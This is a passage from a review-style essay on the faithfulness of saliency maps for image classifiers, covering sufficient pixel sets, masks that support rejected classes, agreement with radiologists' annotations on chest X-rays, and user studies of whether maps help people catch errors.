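| LIME | 7,037 pixels (14%) | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 2,561 pixels on ResNet50 (5%); 30,465 on Swin-T (61%) | 59% |

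The rankings differ greatly in how soon they restore the class, but much less in how soon they restore the confidence. ReX's advantage is therefore mainly in finding a small set of pixels that is enough to restore the class. The gap between 4% and 53% also shows how little such a set reveals about the confidence. The classifiers did not necessarily use half of each photograph, because some of the additional pixels may only have made a heavily masked image look more like the training images, and evidence for and against the class can cancel out before all of it is visible.

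Grad-CAM's large pixel set on Swin-T is consistent with its result on the vision transformer in the ReX paper. Kelly and Chockler attribute the variation to Grad-CAM's dependence on the architecture. Grad-CAM averages gradients over feature maps, a method that comes from convolutional networks, so these results are weak evidence about model-specific methods in general.

The result also depends on the value that replaces masked pixels. The definitions allow any fill, including another photograph, but the experiments set masked pixels to 0, which is black in an ordinary image. A minimal sufficient set therefore cannot contain a black pixel, because masking it changes nothing. It would leave out a ladybug's black spots even if the classifier relied on them. Integrated gradients with a black baseline likewise assigns black pixels zero attribution.

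Kelly and Chockler also helped to build ReX. The comparison favours ReX because the test measures the size of sufficient sets, and ReX ranks pixels by their part in small sufficient sets. LIME and Grad-CAM rank pixels for other purposes. The result is still useful to someone who wants a small sufficient set, but it does not show that ReX's maps cover more of the evidence.

Some indirect evidence suggests that complete sets carry more information than sufficient ones. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, took medical images classified as healthy and looked for small changes that would make the classifier label them diseased. They shifted pixel values towards those in the sufficient or complete set of a similar image classified as diseased. When they allowed only small changes, complete sets worked better, with a success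 rate of 85% for brain scans and 67% for skin lesions. Complete sets are larger, however, so the advantage may simply come from having more pixel values to draw on.

### Different networks keep different pixels

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) compares sufficient regions across architectures. Its method, SEAMS, adjusts a soft mask by gradient descent so that the network's output changes little while the mask stays small. SEAMS fills the area outside the mask with a mixture of blurred and distorted copies of the same photograph. Trędowicz and colleagues call the method model-agnostic because it works with many architectures, but it needs the network's gradients, which makes it a mixed method.

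The masks for a small vision transformer and a small ConvNeXt had an average overlap of only 0.13, measured as the area in both masks divided by the area in either. Repeated searches on the same network gave an average overlap of about 0.6, so chance variation in the search does not explain the low overlap between the two networks. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the architectures rely on different evidence.

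Low overlap alone does not prove this. Two networks could both compute the either-patch function, and a search might return the first patch for one and the second for the other. A stronger test is to run one network on the other's sufficient pixels, as Carter and colleagues did on CIFAR-10 in their overinterpretation study. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% sets with 94.8% accuracy, but networks with two other architectures reached only 27.5% and 29.2% on those sets. A second ResNet18, which differed from the first only in its random training run, reached 25.8%. The differences that SEAMS found may therefore come as much from separate training as from architecture.

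Trędowicz and colleagues also warn that their masks are sufficient only with the chosen fill. A mask can therefore omit evidence that survives blurring.

### Masks that support a rejected class

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, raise the more basic objection that a search can often find pixels that support a class the network rejected, so a set that supports the predicted class may not explain the prediction. A network gave one CIFAR-10 image a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". As the pixels ranked highest by a mask designed for "frog" appeared on a grey background, the average probability of "frog" rose to 0.71. For "cat" in a photograph of a ship, the average was only 0.18.

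All the visible pixels came from the original photograph, but Gupta and colleagues point out that the positions of the grey pixels can also carry a signal, as a frog-shaped hole cut out of the bird would.

They propose two scores for each class. Let f be the network's probability for the class on the whole image, and let g be its average probability as pixels appear in the order of the map. Apart from small constants that keep tiny probabilities from dominating,

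completeness = min(g/f, 1) and soundness = min(f/g, 1).

Completeness here is a graded form of sufficiency, unrelated to the completeness axiom. Soundness is low when a map makes a class look more probable than the network's own estimate. Each image's score on either measure is its worst across classes. The table gives averages for 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

| Ranking | Completeness | Soundness |
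|---|---|---|
| Coarse mask, strong smoothness penalty | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Full-resolution mask, strong smoothness penalty | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Coarse mask, weak smoothness penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Finer or less smooth masks restored the predicted probabilities slightly better, but they also made it much easier to support rejected classes. Their soundness was lower than a random ranking's. A search with more freedom to choose individual pixels can apparently construct evidence as well as find it. This matters for the scattered 5% sets on CIFAR-10, where the search could choose any pixels.

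The objection also applies to masks that do not come from gradients. In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph, a search using only the network's outputs found a set of pixels that the network classifies as "eft". Such a set can be real evidence that the network took into account on the whole image, rather than a trick. Suppose one region adds 5 to a score, another subtracts 3, and the sign of the total decides between two classes. Keeping only the second region then gives the rejected class.

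So the existence of a sufficient set does not show why the network preferred its prediction to the alternatives. It would be useful to run the same search for several rejected classes and compare the sizes of the sets. The set for "ladybug" is informative if it covers 1% of the image and every other class needs at least 30%, but it explains very little if 1% is also enough for "eft".

### How much of the evidence a set can cover

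Sufficiency and coverage can differ widely, as in the following simple model. Suppose an image has ten equally informative regions, and the class score is 1 if at least four are visible and 0 otherwise. Any four regions are then sufficient, and one has to hide seven to lose the class.

| Explanation | Regions included | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient set | 4 | 40% |
| One necessary set | 7 | 70% |
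| One complete or 1-complete set | 7 | 70% |
| Carter and colleagues' collection of separate sets | 4 + 4 | 80% |
| All 210 sufficient sets together | 10 | 100% |

Carter and colleagues' search stops after two sets because the remaining two regions are not sufficient for the class. The collection therefore passes their completeness test but omits a fifth of the evidence. The complete pixel set omits 30%, although it reproduces the original class score exactly.

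If any two regions were enough, a sufficient set would be half as large and cover only 20%. A small sufficient set can therefore mean either that the classifier relies on very little evidence or that it has more than it needs. Hiding the set and running the classifier again helps to distinguish these cases. If the class stays the same, the evidence outside the set is enough to support it. If the class changes, the set was needed, but other regions may still have contributed.

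Listing all 210 sufficient sets would cover every region, but few people would read the list. The rule "any four of these ten regions are sufficient" gives the same information in a usable form, but none of these searches returns one.

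## Comparisons with expert annotations and studies of users

Many evaluations score saliency maps by how well they match the object a person has outlined. If a few pixels of sky are enough for a classifier to recognise a traffic light, a faithful map may mark the sky, and these evaluations would count it as wrong. Other studies give maps to people and measure whether the maps help with a task. A map can score well in either kind of study and still omit much of what the classifier used.

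### The pointing game and segmentation overlap

The pointing game tests only whether a map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box or outline that a person drew around the object. If it does, the map counts as a hit. The hit rate is the share of maps that are hits.

Segmentation overlap considers the whole map. A threshold divides the map into marked and unmarked pixels, and the usual measure is then intersection over union, or IoU:

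IoU = (area that is both marked and annotated) / (area that is marked, annotated or both).

Suppose a classifier recognises a husky from its face and an equally large area of snow, each providing half of the information it uses. The face fills a quarter of the dog's outline.

| What the map marks | IoU with the dog's outline | Pointing game | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and snow | 0.2 | Hit or miss, depending on which is brighter | 1 |
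| The whole dog | 1 | Hit | ½ |
| One pixel of the face | Almost 0 | Hit | Almost 0 |

The first map is correct, but its IoU is only a fifth of that of the second map, which leaves out the snow and marks fur that the classifier ignores. The second and third maps get the same score in the pointing game.

Zhang and colleagues describe the danger as confirmation bias. If a map highlights the object, people conclude that the network used the object, even if it used something else. They still consider such comparisons useful for debugging.

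Haddad and colleagues compared their maps with human outlines in 4,276 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50. Deep Integrated Explanations (DIX), which applies the idea of integrated gradients to the network's intermediate layers, did best overall. Its mean IoU was 0.66, compared with 0.56 for SLOC. However, SLOC did better in the removal tests, where, for example, its insertion area on DenseNet-201 was about eight percentage points larger than that of DIX. Haddad and colleagues accept that a higher overlap need not mean a better explanation.

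The overlap measures also rank the methods differently. Integrated gradients had the lowest mean IoU (0.48) but the second-highest pixel accuracy (0.79), which is the share of pixels that the map and the outline classify the same way. A sparse map can have high pixel accuracy just by leaving most of the background unmarked.

### Chest X-rays compared with radiologists

Medical researchers often use saliency maps to locate disease because classifiers can be trained with only a label for each image, without radiologists spending time drawing outlines. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested how well the maps locate ten findings in the CheXpert dataset. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. As a human benchmark, a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of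 each. The main comparison included only findings that the classifier had detected correctly, so that the maps were not penalised for classification errors.

Saporta and colleagues compared six model-specific methods with one model-free method, occlusion, on DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM generally located findings best, but its intersection over union (IoU) was on average 26.6% lower than the benchmark radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate. The classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the hit rate for these devices was only 0.357.

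Radiologists also disagree about outlines. The benchmark group's highest mean IoU was 0.720, for enlarged hearts. Grad-CAM's regions matched the reference outlines better than the benchmark radiologists' outlines did for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation.

Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and on those with long or irregular shapes. Its regions tended to be larger than the radiologists' and often merged separate areas of disease. A map can therefore have a low IoU because it marks too much, even if it covers the whole lesion.

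In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared eight model-specific methods on two datasets, one for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and one for pneumonia. They treated each pixel's score as a prediction of whether the pixel belonged to the annotated area and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall here is the share of the annotated area that the map marks, which may differ from the share of the classifier's evidence that it marks.

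| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of earlier annotations, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole image segments using integrated gradients, located pneumonia better than a fixed map that ignored the patient's X-ray. SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located it better when the network's weights were random than when they were trained. So a map can match annotations to some extent without reflecting anything the network has learned.

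Arun and colleagues also trained the same architecture twice and compared the two networks' maps on a similarity index where 1 means identical. On the pneumothorax data, XRAI scored 0.643 and SmoothGrad 0.176, while two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.976. Arun and colleagues call this repeatability an ideal trait, but acknowledge that two networks need not have the same explanation. Retrained networks relied on different pixels in Carter and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, so faithful maps could well differ too. XRAI's repeatability may also come partly from the image rather than the network, because its maps changed too little in the randomisation test.

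Some researchers have compared saliency maps with where radiologists look. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), the correlation between one radiologist's gaze and the average of the others was 0.632, while the best version of Grad-CAM reached 0.437. Most of the agreement between radiologists came from a shared tendency to look at the centre of the image. Correcting for this reduced their correlation to 0.028, so gaze is a poor standard for judging what a classifier used.

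### Did the map miss the lesion, or did the classifier?

If a saliency map does not highlight a lesion, the map may have missed evidence that the classifier used, or the classifier may have relied on something else. For example, the classifier might recognise a pneumothorax by the drain inserted to treat it. A map that marked only the drain would then be faithful to the classifier, although a radiologist would reject it.

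Saporta and colleagues imagine two models that classify perfectly, only one of which relies on the diseased area, and two saliency methods, only one of which correctly shows the areas a model relies on. Three of the four combinations give poor localisation, so this result alone cannot show whether the model, the method or both are at fault. In what they call the nightmare scenario, a hospital rejects the sound model because of a bad map. A bad method that simply marks lungs could also make the unsound model look trustworthy.

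Replacing the lesion with a realistic fill and rerunning the classifier would help separate these cases. If the class score falls clearly, the classifier used the lesion, and a map that left it blank was incomplete. If the score stays the same, the classifier may have ignored the lesion or had enough evidence elsewhere, as in the either-patch function.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from a US hospital, then tested both models on images from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On the Stanford images, DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps had a hit rate of 0.541 for all annotated findings and 0.687 for those the network had flagged as present. Some of the misses therefore occurred where the network had not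 detected the disease, so a faithful map may have had little to show. The transformer's hit rate was lower for flagged findings (0.151) than for all findings (0.368). This suggests a problem with Grad-CAM on that network, although the transformer may also have used evidence outside the annotated areas.

When DenseNet missed a finding, its saliency map for that finding was usually more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was absent. Chapagai and colleagues interpret this as a near miss, in which the network had evidence for the disease but not enough to exceed its threshold. The network's score already provided the same information.

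Another approach is to build the explanation into the classifier. *MedicalPatchNet* does this for chest X-rays with a patch-based network. The network's average AUROC over ten findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network. If the map comes directly from the patch scores behind the prediction, a lesion left unmarked is a failure of the classifier rather than of a separate saliency method.

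### What recent medical studies add

Chapagai and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to the same two networks. They estimated SHAP values from gradients, so LIME was the only model-free method. For each map, they divided the share of positive relevance inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A map that spreads relevance evenly over the image has a value of 1.

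The two model-free methods, LIME and SHAP, did not consistently agree more with each other than with Grad-CAM, which is model-specific. On DenseNet, this measure correlated well between Grad-CAM and SHAP (0.66 to 0.79, depending on the hospital), but LIME's correlation with either was only 0.06 to 0.45. On the transformer, LIME and SHAP correlated at 0.51 to 0.62, and Grad-CAM was the outlier.

The main question was whether the measure could warn users that a particular finding was a false alarm. The table gives the probability that a correct finding from DenseNet scores higher on the measure than a false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The LIME and SHAP figures come from smaller samples.

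| Warning signal | Training hospital | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| The network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.685 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.484 | 0.618 |
| LIME | 0.496 | 0.600 |
| SHAP | 0.454 | 0.556 |

The maps were not useful for flagging errors at the training hospital, and in Hanoi they were less useful than the model's confidence. When Chapagai and colleagues added the Grad-CAM measure to an error detector calibrated at the training hospital, the results ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi, adding the measure made the detector for DenseNet worse.

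Their explanation is that a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence, usually in the chest. This DenseNet has the final layers CAM requires, so a map can account for the whole logit except its bias and still not show that the prediction is wrong. The measure is also too coarse to test coverage, because a map that marks one lung and omits the other can still score high.

Agreement with experts varies widely in other recent studies. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional network without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 maps marked the slice with the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 for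 Grad-CAM on 912 CT images.

The standards for success also vary. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* reports a mean IoU of 0.08 but calls the localisation "partial but clinically relevant". In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps of correctly classified X-rays, and 95% showed "complete or partial" correspondence with the expected abnormality. Because the 95% combines the two categories, it doesn't show how many maps left out part of the abnormality.

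### Can people use the maps to catch errors?

Controlled user studies have tested whether maps help people judge if a prediction is correct or predict what the classifier will do. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, studied the first task with 320 lay participants. Participants saw photographs with a ResNet-34's predicted label and confidence, then decided whether each label was correct. Some also saw a heat map or three similar training photographs. One type of heat map came from a program that finds prominent objects without using the classifier. The classifier labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly, and the rest had been subtly altered to cause errors.

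| Additional information | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of prominent objects | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three heat maps did not differ significantly, so information about the classifier apparently added little beyond an outline of the main object. Heat maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the others by how often such cases occur in ImageNet. Accuracy was then 84.8% with confidence alone and up to 88.8% with a heat map.

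People did significantly worse on dog breeds with extremal perturbation maps than with no map. Extremal perturbation had the highest coverage in Li and colleagues' comparison, so good coverage may not make a map useful for this task. Pointing and overlap scores also correlated weakly with users' accuracy, at most 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in the other cases.

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. They tested one post-hoc method, Grad-CAM, and several networks with built-in explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. With Grad-CAM maps for bird images, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

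In another task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes, without the class names, and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right for 71.2% of the birds that the network had classified correctly, but for only 26.4% of the misclassified birds. When asked instead which class the network had predicted, they were right for 53.6% of the misclassified birds. Participants could therefore learn something from the maps about the network's choice but almost nothing about whether that choice was wrong, as one would expect if the maps describe the classifier rather than the bird.

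*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tests most directly whether people understand the classifier. Its 1,150 online participants first studied images alongside the classifier's predictions and saliency maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without maps, so they had to have learned a general rule. The table gives their accuracy relative to people who had trained without maps, so a value above 1 means the maps helped.

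| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Maps helped most with the husky and wolf classifier, which relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. They also helped people learn how a classifier distinguished leaves, a task difficult for non-experts. No method helped on an ImageNet task in which the classifier got half of the images wrong. Occlusion, the only model-free method, performed similarly to the model-specific ones in all three tasks, so the results do not favour either family. Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness measures did not predict which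 methods would help.

The recent lung CT study is more favourable. Three radiologists read the 912 images first without Grad-CAM and then with it, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. However, they had already seen every scan once before they used Grad-CAM, which could account for some of the improvement. A heat map over a suspected tumour also reveals the model's answer, which may help whether or not the map explains that answer.

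### Are partial maps good enough?

None of these studies isolated the harm done by omitted regions. The lung CT study counted about three to five images in which Grad-CAM missed a lesion or marked it too faintly, but did not report whether those maps misled the radiologists. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) came closer in its design. Three radiologists judged 160 X-rays, first without a map and then with one. The maps included ten made from expert outlines and ten random ones, but a random map differs from a good one in many ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of omission. To measure that effect, researchers could take a classifier whose evidence they know, show some users a complete map and others the same map with one relevant region erased, and compare their decisions.

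Partial maps can still be useful for finding flaws, because one marked region that should not matter is enough to reveal a problem. If a reliable map marks snow in photographs of huskies, it shows the flaw even if it omits half of the dog. Colin and colleagues also argue that an explanation has to be simple enough to understand. A list of all the network's weights would contain everything needed to predict its answers but would be too complex for anyone to use.

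Partial maps can mislead people about the areas they leave unmarked. If a map leaves drains unmarked, a hospital can conclude that the classifier ignores them only if it knows that the map covers all the evidence. Omission can also make a map more persuasive. A map of a husky that shows the face and leaves out the snow looks more sensible than a complete one, and Kim and colleagues found that people readily believe wrong predictions that come with an explanation. A partial map can therefore justify further investigation of the regions it marks, but these studies do not support a radiologist treating the unmarked areas as irrelevant to the prediction or free of disease.
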